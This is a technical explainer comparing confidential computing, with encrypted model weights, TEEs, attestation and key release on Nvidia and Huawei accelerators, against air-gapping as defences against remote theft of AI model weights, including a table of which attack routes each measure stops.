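# Confidential computing and encrypted model weights compared with air-gapping

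## Model weights, remote attackers and the two kinds of protection

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Running the model consists of arithmetic on these numbers, so anyone who copies them can run it. A developer can protect the weights from thieves working over a network in two ways. An air gap removes every connection between the machines that hold the weights and outside networks. Confidential computing leaves the machines connected but keeps the weights encrypted and gives the key only to hardware that has passed a check.

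The choice matters because an air gap rules out much of what developers do with their models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, notes that the common uses of frontier models (the most capable of their time) need high online availability, typically through an interface that customers' software calls over the internet. A fully disconnected machine cannot offer that. If confidential computing kept out the same attackers, a developer could protect its model weights without giving up the online service.

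### What a thief would take

To produce an answer, a computer turns the input into numbers and multiplies them by large tables of weights, layer after layer. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, the largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, also called parameters. The size of the weight file depends on the number of parameters and the number of bits used to store each one.

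Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts or file sizes, but a recent Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, gives a fair idea of both. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in the release-day blog entry *27th July 2026*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted at the launch that the model finished just behind the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, so the weights of a leading closed model probably take up space of the same order of magnitude.

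A 1.56-terabyte file fits on one ordinary disk drive. Copying it takes about three and a half hours over a steady connection of one gigabit per second, and more than 140 days at one megabit per second. The file's size therefore gives the defender something to watch for and a reason to restrict outgoing traffic, but it is only a modest obstacle on a fast, unmonitored connection.

A thief needs only one copy of the weights to avoid nearly all of the expense of developing the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including data and research. The same report estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the architecture (the order and layout of the mathematical operations), and may be able to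 infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The developer's usage limits and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't apply to the stolen copy, and the developer can't take that copy back. RAND reported in 2024 that one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked permanently in this way.

### Who counts as remote

Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007) classifies attacks by where they begin. An inside attack comes from someone who uses authorised access in ways the owner did not approve, and an outside attack comes from an unauthorised user beyond the security perimeter. A remote attacker is an outsider who works only through networks, with nobody at the machine and no recruited insider, so a burglar in the server room is an outsider but not a remote attacker.

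An attacker who logs in with an engineer's stolen password is still remote, because the engineer did not agree to help. The same is true of an attacker who plants malicious code in a software package that the developer later downloads, or who infects an office laptop and waits for its unsuspecting owner to carry a file to an isolated machine. Someone who bribes an administrator or alters a chip at the factory is not a remote attacker. Distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers, happens over networks, but it produces an imitation of the model's behaviour, and the weights never leave the server.

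RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably withstand: amateurs at Security Level 1 (SL1), professional but opportunistic hackers at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions at SL4, and most top-priority operations by the most capable states at SL5. The scale covers break-ins and bribery as well as hacking, so a developer cannot reach the higher levels by stopping only remote attackers.

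To steal model weights remotely, an attacker might first break into an employee's neglected home computer. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, where a breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had existed for more than two years. After breaking into such a computer, the attacker could collect passwords or login tokens and enter the company's systems as that employee.

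The intruder next tries to move from an ordinary account to a powerful one. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into zones for access, management, computing and storage. Users, administrators and customers' requests all enter through the access zone. Administrators configure the machines and control identities in the management zone, so it is an intruder's natural target. With an administrator's powers, the intruder can look for the weights in storage, in the memory of a server running the model, or in a forgotten, less secure copy. Finally, the intruder sends the file out, either all at once or in small portions that resemble normal traffic.

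On this route, the attacker needs a connection to send instructions to the compromised machines and to get the file out. An air gap blocks both. Confidential computing leaves both open and is meant to keep the intruder from getting a readable copy of the weights in between.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. Security engineers distinguish three states in which data may need encryption: at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use by a processor.

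Encryption at rest protects the weights from someone who steals the disk or copies the encrypted file but lacks the key. It protects them much less from an intruder who controls the server, because the server needs the key to load the model. The intruder can use the same key or wait until the weights are loaded and read them from memory. Similarly, encryption in transit protects the weights from eavesdroppers but not from anyone who controls the machine at either end.

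In the traditional cloud, data is encrypted at rest and in transit but decrypted for processing, according to *Hardware-Enabled Security*, another NIST draft (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026). Decryption is needed because the processor multiplies inputs by the actual values of the weights, which ordinary encryption scrambles. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on numbers that stay encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not mature enough for the scale and speed that running an AI model requires.

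An ordinary server therefore keeps the weights unencrypted in memory for as long as the model runs. The server's own software, called the host, can read them there, and so can an attacker who takes over the host. The host consists of the firmware, the operating system and, where several customers or tasks share the machine, the hypervisor, which creates and controls virtual machines.

Confidential computing is meant to protect data in use. The weights are encrypted outside a protected boundary in the hardware, but inside it the processor decrypts them and computes on the plain numbers. A readable copy therefore still exists, and the security of the scheme depends on who can get at it. Descriptions of confidential computing, including the NIST draft's, often speak of data that stays encrypted even during processing, which can mislead readers about this.

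### What counts as an air gap

In Shirey's 2007 glossary, two systems are separated by an air gap if they have no physical connection and data moves between them only by hand, under human control. The glossary's example is a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another. The definition does not mention radio. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), part of a discussion among certificate authorities and browser makers, replies to proposed wordings that would also exclude wireless links, as any sensible modern reading has to.

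The term "air gap" is also used more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps beside physical ones and rates both as less robust than the physical kind. This looser sense is of little use for a comparison with confidential computing, since a system behind a logical barrier may still have a cable running to the outside.

A network behind a firewall is not air-gapped. The firewall inspects traffic and blocks only what its rules forbid, so an attacker can try to make malicious traffic resemble the permitted kind. Guo and Tomlinson consider firewalls and virtual private networks (encrypted tunnels, often used by remote staff) frequently inadequate against stolen credentials and supply chain attacks, both of which remote attackers use.

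Isolated sites joined by encrypted links are harder to classify. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, specifies a network that it calls air-gapped. The network has no external connections, but it may span several facilities, including remote offices, if every link between them passes through encryption devices from at least two suppliers. Within this network, the machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights are kept in "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single facility and may have no direct network connection to another enclave, but code and requests still reach it from the surrounding network through controlled interfaces.

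Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure the long-distance connections against a nation-state. Guo and Tomlinson raise a related worry that connecting several data centres to train one model exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic or insert themselves between the two ends.

By Shirey's definition, such sites are connected to one another. They are isolated from everyone else only while the encryption devices work, so part of their isolation is cryptographic. A developer who accepts this arrangement already relies, for the links, on the kind of assurance that confidential computing offers for the servers, though a link encryptor is much simpler than a server full of AI chips. Confidential computing should therefore be compared with a system that has no network path to the outside, where people physically carry data in and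 out.

### Trusted execution, attestation and key release

Confidential computing runs programs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer whose memory the processor is meant to close off from the host. A program in the TEE can work on decrypted data that the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read or alter. The hardware also disables debugging tools that would let an administrator watch the program run. In current cloud services, the TEE often contains a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover them too, and Nvidia sells GPUs that support it.

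Attestation is meant to let a developer verify remotely that a server really has a TEE. Without that check, the TEE would be of little use to the developer. The hardware computes a short digital fingerprint of each software component that has started, puts the fingerprints into a report, and signs the report with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The developer, or a service acting for the developer, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. A valid signature and matching fingerprints show that the approved software is running on genuine hardware. They do not show that the software is free of flaws, because a program with a security hole can still match its expected fingerprint.

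Key release makes decrypting the weights conditional on attestation. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a separate key service. When a server starts up, it sends its attestation report to the key service, which checks it against a policy that may require a particular software version, up-to-date firmware and verified hardware. If the report meets the policy, the service encrypts the key so that only that TEE can decrypt it. Bartock and colleagues built a prototype this way, in which an encrypted model analysed sample health data on a rented cloud machine. They claim only that the key stays hidden from the cloud provider "under normal operation", on a platform that is patched and attested.

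An intruder who copies the stored file from such a system gets terabytes of ciphertext. To steal the model, the intruder must obtain the key, break into the TEE, or make the approved program inside it leak the weights.

### The test for substitution

Confidential computing can replace an air gap only if it also stops the remote attackers that an air gap would stop, and if defenders can be about as confident that it will.

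This test counts every attack that needs only a network connection and excludes attacks that defeat both measures. For example, if an employee unknowingly carries infected media into an isolated room and the weights later leave the same way, the air gap has failed too, so a similar failure of confidential computing would be no reason to keep the gap. Blocking most network attacks would be valuable, but it would not make the two measures interchangeable.

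A defender's confidence in either protection depends on how much has to go right. For a truly disconnected system, the defender has to be sure that no cable or radio link exists and that people control whatever is carried across by hand. Confidential computing relies on a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. This includes the processor and its firmware, the key service and the approved program, and a remote attacker might be able to exploit a mistake in any of them.

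How much confidence a protection must provide depends on the attacker. At SL5, Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Confidential computing could be secure enough against a criminal group but not against an attacker with those resources.

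## How encrypted weights are stored, unlocked and run on a GPU

A developer who relies on confidential computing has to trust every component that handles the key or the decrypted weights. One way to find those components is to follow a weight file, such as Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file, from disk to GPU.

Nvidia's documents describe how the system is supposed to work. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Ohio State University checked this independently by reverse-engineering the protection on Nvidia's H100 GPU. They attached one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server, modified Nvidia's open-source drivers to log the traffic between the two, and substituted their own copy of the encryption library that Nvidia's closed software calls. They could not inspect the GPU's firmware, so they inferred parts of their account from this traffic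 and from Nvidia's patents and talks.

### A key for the file and a key for the key

The developer first generates a random data key, typically 256 bits long, and encrypts the weights with it. The usual cipher is AES-GCM, which also computes an authentication tag for each piece of data, so decryption fails if anyone has altered that piece. One AES-GCM operation can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes, so the software must split a 1.56-terabyte file into at least 23 pieces, and it normally uses many more.

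The data key now needs protecting, but it is only 32 bytes long. The developer encrypts it with a second key, the master key, and can then store this "wrapped" data key on the same disk as the weights. Engineers call this envelope encryption. The master key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. Software sends the HSM the wrapped data key and gets back the plain data key.

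HSMs are made for short operations, so passing terabytes through one every time a server starts would be impractical. With two layers of encryption, the HSM only processes the 32-byte data key. The developer can also replace the master key by rewrapping the data key, without re-encrypting the weights, and can give each model its own data key so that the loss of one exposes only that model.

An HSM prevents an intruder from copying the master key, but an intruder with stolen credentials that allow unwrapping can still get the HSM to return the data key. The data key also has to leave the HSM, because the HSM cannot run the model. Confidential computing is meant to address both problems by making unwrapping depend on attestation and delivering the data key straight into a TEE.

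### Starting the virtual machine and the GPU

The host starts a confidential virtual machine using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor gives the virtual machine its own temporary key, and a circuit in the memory controller encrypts data as it is written to the memory chips and decrypts it as it is read back. The host cannot access this private memory, but it still assigns processor time, disks and network connections to the virtual machine. The processor also records the software fingerprints for the attestation report.

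The GPU has its own memory, firmware and control processors, and connects to the CPU over a link called PCIe. Gu and colleagues found that its security functions are spread over several components. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. A third processor, SEC2, checks and decrypts incoming commands. Copy engines, which contain encryption hardware, move data in and out of the GPU.

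Even this division of labour is partly guesswork. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia engineers said the Foundation Security Processor handles attestation and the switch into confidential mode, but in the company's patents SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues point out that this difference doesn't affect security, since users have to trust both components.

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region that the host cannot read. Once the cores that do the arithmetic have worked on data in this region, they cannot access memory outside it. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it first. A faulty calculation therefore cannot write the weights directly to memory the host can read.

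A firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations through which software configures the chip. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the entire 16-megabyte address range through which the host normally reaches these registers, in roughly 4.2 million four-byte fields. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 fields) with it on.

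Nvidia has not published what those 1,042 fields do. Some have to stay accessible so that the host can manage the GPU, and nothing in the study suggests that they reveal weights. But the scan only read the registers, so it does not show which of them the host can still change.

### The handshake

Everything that passes between the virtual machine and the GPU crosses hardware and memory that the host controls, so the two sides need shared keys. When Nvidia's driver loads inside the virtual machine, it opens a session with the GPU System Processor using the industry standard SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes this as a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each side combines its own secret number with a public number from the other to get the same result, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the public numbers.

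The two sides derive 44 keys from this shared secret, according to conference slides by Gu and colleagues. The GPU System Processor and SEC2 have six each, and the eight copy engines have the other 32. Every copy engine has separate keys for each direction and for ordinary programs and the operating system.

Each encrypted message also uses a value called an initialisation vector, which both sides increase by one after every message. If an attacker records a message and resends it later, decryption fails because the receiver's vector has changed. The same key and vector must never encrypt two different messages, so long-running systems should change their keys periodically.

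According to release notes from Nvidia (2025), changing keys during operation did not work in August 2025 on Blackwell GPUs or in the mode that joins several Hopper GPUs. Hopper is the H100's generation, and Blackwell is the next one. In the multi-GPU Hopper mode, someone with full control of the host could keep collecting data encrypted under the same keys, and the operator had to restart the virtual machine to get new ones. This weakens the safety margin, but Nvidia describes no practical attack that uses it.

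### Checking the GPU's identity

The virtual machine also has to verify that it is connected to a real Nvidia GPU with approved firmware, because a Diffie-Hellman exchange alone does not identify the device at the other end. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a private identity key into each chip. According to Nertney, the company keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key, though customers have to take this on trust.

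To request a report, software in the virtual machine generates a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU includes this number in its report so that an old report will not pass verification. It signs the report with an attestation key derived from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. A chain of five certificates links this key to Nvidia. According to Gu and colleagues, the first certificate covers the attestation key, the second covers the individual GPU, the third covers the facility that issued the GPU's identity, the fourth covers the GPU model, and the fifth is Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

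The verifier then compares up to 64 measurements in the report with the values Nvidia publishes for that version of the firmware and driver. It normally fetches these values from Nvidia's servers, along with the current list of revoked certificates. Nertney mentions a local alternative for air-gapped sites but warns that the revocation data at such sites may be out of date. A developer can therefore use confidential computing behind an air gap, but has to carry the updates in by hand.

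If everything matches, the software marks the GPU as ready for work. This mark is a weak safeguard because, according to Nvidia's release notes, users can also set it by hand, and it is set by default in a developer mode that reopens some debugging functions. A GPU in developer mode fails attestation, so the weights are still safe in that case as long as the key service requires a valid report.

### Releasing the key

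The CPU also produces a signed report, which covers the virtual machine's software. In Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a verification service must check the CPU and GPU evidence together before the virtual machine can receive the model's decryption key. In Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI*, a key broker performs the final step by sending the key into the protected memory.

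The data key must reach only this virtual machine, even though the host carries the message. The virtual machine commonly generates a temporary key pair and puts a fingerprint of the public key in the CPU's signed report. Once the report passes, the key service has the HSM unwrap the data key. The service then encrypts the data key with that public key, so the host can delay or destroy the message but cannot read it.

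All of this depends on the reports being genuine, and researchers with physical access to servers have forged them. It also depends on who controls the policy. In Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner decides which software measurements to approve, and a separate authority enforces the decision. Neither of them runs the host, and the company that does never gets the keys.

That division exists by default when an AI developer rents machines from a cloud provider, but a developer with its own data centre has to create it deliberately. If one administrator's account can both change the release policy and install new software, an intruder who takes over the account can approve a program that sends out the weights, and the attestation report would still be accurate.

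### Moving the weights to the GPU

The approved program now reads the encrypted file and decrypts it piece by piece in the virtual machine's private memory. The program can read the decrypted weights there, while the memory chips hold them encrypted under the virtual machine's temporary memory key.

The GPU cannot read this private memory either, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights again with one of the 44 session keys and places them in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The host can read the buffer, but its contents are encrypted. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the data, checks the authentication tag and writes the decrypted weights into the GPU's protected region.

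Gu and colleagues could not fully confirm this last step for the weights themselves, because the weights travel through closed parts of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. The researchers saw CUDA obtain the copy engines' keys and reasoned that large transfers must use them, but they marked the security of this path as unknown. The weights very likely cross PCIe in encrypted form, given Nvidia's documents and the keys the researchers observed, but nobody outside the company seems to have verified this from end to end.

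A newer method removes the bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain how two standards, TDISP and IDE, allow the virtual machine to accept a GPU into its TEE. The GPU can then access the virtual machine's private memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this. According to Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs were still using bounce buffers as of Nvidia's driver version 590, and the first code supporting the new method only entered the Linux kernel in February 2026.

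### Whether the weights are readable in GPU memory

Published accounts conflict on whether weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext there while the GPU works on them. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* says that models stay "cryptographically protected throughout the entire lifecycle of execution", and Nertney's 2023 paper mentions keys that encrypt the memories of both the virtual machine and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) uses the vaguer word "protected" for weights in GPU memory.

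Gu and colleagues are right about the H100. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds unencrypted weights, and the firewall and access rules prevent the host from accessing them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which measured H100s in confidential mode, also describes their HBM as unencrypted.

The evidence for Blackwell is less complete. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its HBM, but no cloud provider offered the chip in confidential mode at the time, so the paper could not test this. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, states that both Hopper and Blackwell leave HBM unencrypted. It argues that encrypting each read would slow the GPU down too much, because the GPU reads the weights again for every step of its output.

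Nvidia's August 2025 release notes fit this second account better. They state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with separate memory chips, encrypts traffic to those chips. Their description of the B200, a data-centre GPU with HBM, is nearly identical but omits that statement. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia encrypts memory traffic where someone could attach a probe to the circuit board, and leaves HBM unencrypted because it is sealed in the same package as the processor.

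Which account of Blackwell is correct matters little against a remote attacker. With this kind of memory encryption, the hardware automatically decrypts data for any program that has permission to read it, so malicious software that got past the access rules would receive unencrypted weights in either case. Encrypting HBM would mainly help against someone who physically opened the package and probed the memory.

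### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

The H100 in Gu and colleagues' experiment had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1.56-terabyte model would need at least 20 such GPUs. Protecting a model that large therefore requires protection that extends beyond one GPU, and Nvidia's three most recent generations differ most in how far it extends.

Hopper was the first to offer a full confidential mode, initially with a single GPU for each virtual machine. Nvidia later added Protected PCIe, a mode in which one virtual machine controls eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. To maintain speed, this mode leaves traffic unencrypted on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches, and the host has no direct control over either. A remote attacker would therefore have no easy way to read the NVLink traffic, though someone with a physical probe might.

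While a model runs, NVLink carries mostly intermediate results. Each GPU usually receives its own share of the weights from the CPU, although some programs load weights into one GPU and copy them to the others. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so a larger model has to span several servers. In confidential mode, GPUs cannot exchange data directly with network cards, so traffic between servers has to pass through the virtual machines, where software can encrypt it.

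Blackwell adds encryption on NVLink, but Nvidia's August 2025 software still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. By 2026, Nvidia listed support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with encrypted links. Eight B300s have more than two terabytes of memory, enough to run a model like Kimi K3 inside a single protected environment.

Rubin, the next generation, extends this environment to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, it encrypts data in transit on every bus. Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale TEE. These are the manufacturer's claims, and nobody has yet published a study of Rubin like Gu and colleagues' study of the H100. Encrypting every bus does not mean that HBM is encrypted, because a bus only carries data between components.

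### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and an H100 GPU, and looked for anything a hostile host could read or change. They found unencrypted information about the traffic, but it did not expose any weights.

The contents of the commands that the driver sends to the GPU System Processor are encrypted, but the headers and the markers showing which command comes next are not. They sit in shared memory, along with a table of their addresses. An attacker who controls the host can find the table by scanning memory for a page whose first entry is its own address. The header of a long command then often reveals the command's type.

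The host can also change the markers. This may let it make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder genuine commands, though it cannot forge a command because the authentication tag would no longer match. Gu and colleagues consider this a partial loss of integrity, but they did not turn it into an attack that extracts data.

Timing also leaks a little information. Over the life of one virtual machine, the researchers recorded 4,394 small memory transfers through the GPU System Processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so someone watching the command channel could tell the larger transfers from the smaller ones.

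SEC2 is another weak point because it can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so the signals it sends when it finishes a task are unprotected. One of its tasks is to wipe memory that a program no longer needs. The host can see the wiping commands but can't tamper with them, because the driver signs them. However, the host may be able to tamper with the signal that reports that the wipe is complete.

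The researchers reported these findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers and making the timing more uniform. The leaks look minor for weight theft. Knowing the size and order of some transfers doesn't help anyone reconstruct trillions of numbers, although it could give hints about the model's architecture, which a thief also needs. The greater worry is how much of the system they could not examine. Nvidia had to adapt a large body of older software to rules it was never written for, and outsiders would have difficulty noticing a serious mistake in the closed parts.

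### What the threat models exclude

Nvidia's threat model (the attacks its design is supposed to withstand) includes attacks by someone who controls the host. The company aims to stop anyone with privileged access to the host, storage or network from seeing weights or keys "through normal platform control".

Nvidia also says that confidential computing does not protect against a malicious software image from the model's provider, vulnerable code inside the virtual machine, or an application that logs the data it handles. It offers no protection if someone compromises an administrator of the attestation or key-release service. It also does not cover physical attacks, denial of service, or side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing.

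The list has changed over time. Nertney's 2023 paper listed "basic physical attacks" among the threats the H100 should withstand, including interposers (small circuits that tap the traffic) on PCIe and on the CPU's memory. It excluded only sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. The paper also described steps against side channels, such as switching off the GPU's performance counters and restricting what remote management tools can access. Nvidia may still take these steps, but it no longer claims in its threat model that they are enough.

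Physical attacks and denial of service have little bearing on remote theft, but the other exclusions matter because an attacker can exploit vulnerable code or an administrator's stolen password from anywhere. Malicious images are a risk even though the developer doesn't want to steal its own model. If an attacker tampers with the software before the developer approves it, the altered program will have the fingerprints that the key service checks for.

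### Dependence on the CPU

Nvidia's GPU protection requires a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. For AMD, Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend the SEV-SNP version, which also guards against tampering with memory. The GPU needs this CPU support because it does not communicate with the developer directly. The key service sends the data key to the virtual machine, which also holds all 44 session keys.

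An attacker who can read the virtual machine's memory therefore gets the data key and can decrypt any stolen copy of the file. An attacker who controls the software inside the virtual machine can make the GPU send back the weights, which the copy engines would encrypt with a key the attacker now has. So Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both the AMD and Intel designs.

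Rubin still has this dependence because the CPU remains inside the protected boundary. However, the CPUs in its racks are Nvidia's own, so a customer has to trust one supplier instead of two.

Another approach assumes that even the host's CPU may be hostile. *Ascend-CC* (2024) describes such a system on Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU) that does the same job as a GPU. *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, presents a similar design on the same chip in more detail. In this design, the CPU needs no TEE, and the developer only has to trust the NPU.

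In GuardAIn, the developer sets up a key directly with the neural processing unit (NPU), which has a small hardware security module on the chip. The host loads the encrypted model into the NPU's memory but cannot decrypt it. When the host issues the command to run the model, the NPU cuts off the host's access to that memory and starts decrypting only after its memory manager has confirmed that the host is locked out. The decrypted weights stay in locked memory until the model is unloaded or the chip resets.

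Even when the memory is locked, the host writes the list of tasks that the NPU carries out, so a hostile host could add one that copies some of the weights into the output. To prevent this, the model's owner computes an authentication code over the programs that make up the model and their order, and the customer adds codes that also cover the programs' addresses in memory. The NPU recalculates the codes and stops if any differ. When the model has finished, the NPU encrypts the output with the customer's key before the host can access it.

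Dhar and colleagues built a working prototype by changing about 2,000 lines of code, and it slowed most of the language models they tested by less than 0.1%. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

GuardAIn protects a single NPU and would be difficult to scale up. Dividing a model among several NPUs would mean encrypting the traffic between them. The links between NPUs carry 60 gigabytes per second, but an NPU's processor cores can encrypt at most about 6 gigabytes per second. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that encrypting this traffic would take dedicated hardware, which Nvidia has built into its own GPUs.

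A design that doesn't trust the CPU still requires a good deal of trust in other parts. The NPU runs its own small version of Linux, and a flaw in its firmware could expose the weights just as a flaw in a virtual machine could. The host can still see the model's structure, which it needs to set up the tasks. Dhar and colleagues, like Nvidia, exclude side channels from the threats they consider. They also exclude bugs in the model's own programs that might copy weights into an answer. Their security analysis is informal and the design remains a research prototype, so a developer who wants to run a frontier model with encrypted weights today still has to trust the CPU.

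## Which remote attacks each measure stops in principle

An air gap should keep a remote attacker from reaching any machine that holds the weights. Confidential computing should still protect the weights after the attacker has taken over most of those machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model allows for an attacker who completely controls every server, network and storage system involved in running the model, except for the inside of the TEE.

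A threat model can show which attacks a measure should stop if everything works as designed, but not whether the real hardware works that way. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including burglary and bribery. The six routes compared here cover the main ones open to a remote attacker.

For this comparison, encryption at rest means the stored weights are encrypted and a key service gives the key to any account with permission. Confidential computing adds the TEE and requires the key service to check an attestation report before releasing the key. With an air gap, the weights, the servers and the key service are on the isolated side, and people carry data in and out by hand.

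| Remote route | Encryption at rest | Confidential computing | Air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of stored files or backups | Stops it if the thief lacks the key | Same, and fewer machines ever receive the key | Stops it for copies inside the gap |
| Takeover of the host | Fails while the model runs | Stops it if the hardware has no exploitable flaw | Stops it |
| Takeover of the software inside the TEE | Fails | Fails | Stops it |
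| Stolen credentials that can request keys | Fails | Stops it unless they can also change the release policy | Stops it |
| Malicious update that passes signing | Fails | Fails unless a reviewer notices | Lets the code in, but leaves it no network route out |
| Copying behaviour through the public interface | Fails | Fails | Stops it by ending the public service |

### Stored files and backups

Confidential computing encrypts the weight file with the same cipher as encryption at rest, so a stolen file is no safer. But it releases the key only to attested TEEs, which leaves fewer places to steal the key from.

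Neither measure protects an unencrypted copy of the model. RAND treats extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route and cites Uber, where attackers found user data in backups outside the main production systems. AI developers easily produce such copies because training saves checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model) and researchers copy models for experiments. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss only how to run a finished model securely, and they warn that insecure backups may defeat its confidentiality. If the model is trained outside a TEE, an unencrypted copy exists before the protected system receives the model, and they advise destroying that copy as soon as the encrypted one is ready.

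An air gap also doesn't protect copies left outside it, such as a forgotten checkpoint on a connected server. But a remote thief can't copy a correctly isolated file, while they can still copy the ciphertext of a correctly encrypted file on a connected server. They can then keep it until someone leaks the key or breaks the encryption, which is known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

Quantum computers could eventually help a thief who has copied the encrypted weights, but they threaten the message that delivers the key more than the file itself. If the key service encrypts the data key with RSA or elliptic curves, as much current software does, someone who recorded that message could recover the data key with a large enough quantum computer. Newer cryptographic standards address this problem. The risk matters mostly for models that will still be valuable or dangerous many years from now.

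### A hostile host

Encryption at rest alone does not protect a running model's weights from anyone who controls the host. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an AI developer's confidential hosting service, notes that this includes the company that supplies the servers.

Confidential computing is meant to counter exactly this attack, but not to make it impossible. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, wants this route to no longer be "an economically or logically viable attack". Economic viability depends on the attacker's budget, and a state with a billion dollars to spend may pay for attacks that no criminal group would consider.

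An air gap stops a remote attacker from reaching the host. But if malicious software arrives on a disk that someone carries in, an ordinary isolated server has no second barrier around the decrypted weights. Confidential computing adds one, so it is still useful inside an air gap.

Some companies also want confidential computing to protect their users' privacy. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that if users' queries and the weights share one protected environment, a thief has to break the protections on the queries to take the weights. This gives a developer two reasons to pay for strong protection. However, sharing the environment also means that a program with access to the decrypted weights continually processes untrusted input.

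### Flaws in the trusted code

Confidential computing is designed to protect against a hostile host, but it relies on the code inside the TEE being trustworthy. That code must read the weights and, on a public service, accept requests from the internet. If a flaw in the code lets a remote attacker run commands, those commands run inside the TEE with the code's access to the decrypted weights.

Attestation would not normally reveal the intrusion, because the flawed program is the approved one. The key service has also already released the key, so another check would come too late.

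Researchers have found many such flaws in the programs that serve models. In August 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed three in Triton, Nvidia's open-source server program. According to Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, a remote attacker could combine them to take complete control of the server without logging in, then steal the models on it. Nvidia fixed them in version 25.07, which also fixed two flaws that Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes. Those two both scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. A remote attacker could use them to crash the service, and Trail of Bits considered remote code execution also realistic.

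NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that allowed remote code execution in vLLM, another popular server program, before version 0.14.1. Two more flaws in Triton let attackers bypass its login check and might have let them run code. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026), from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, rates the first at 9.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the second at only 6.5.

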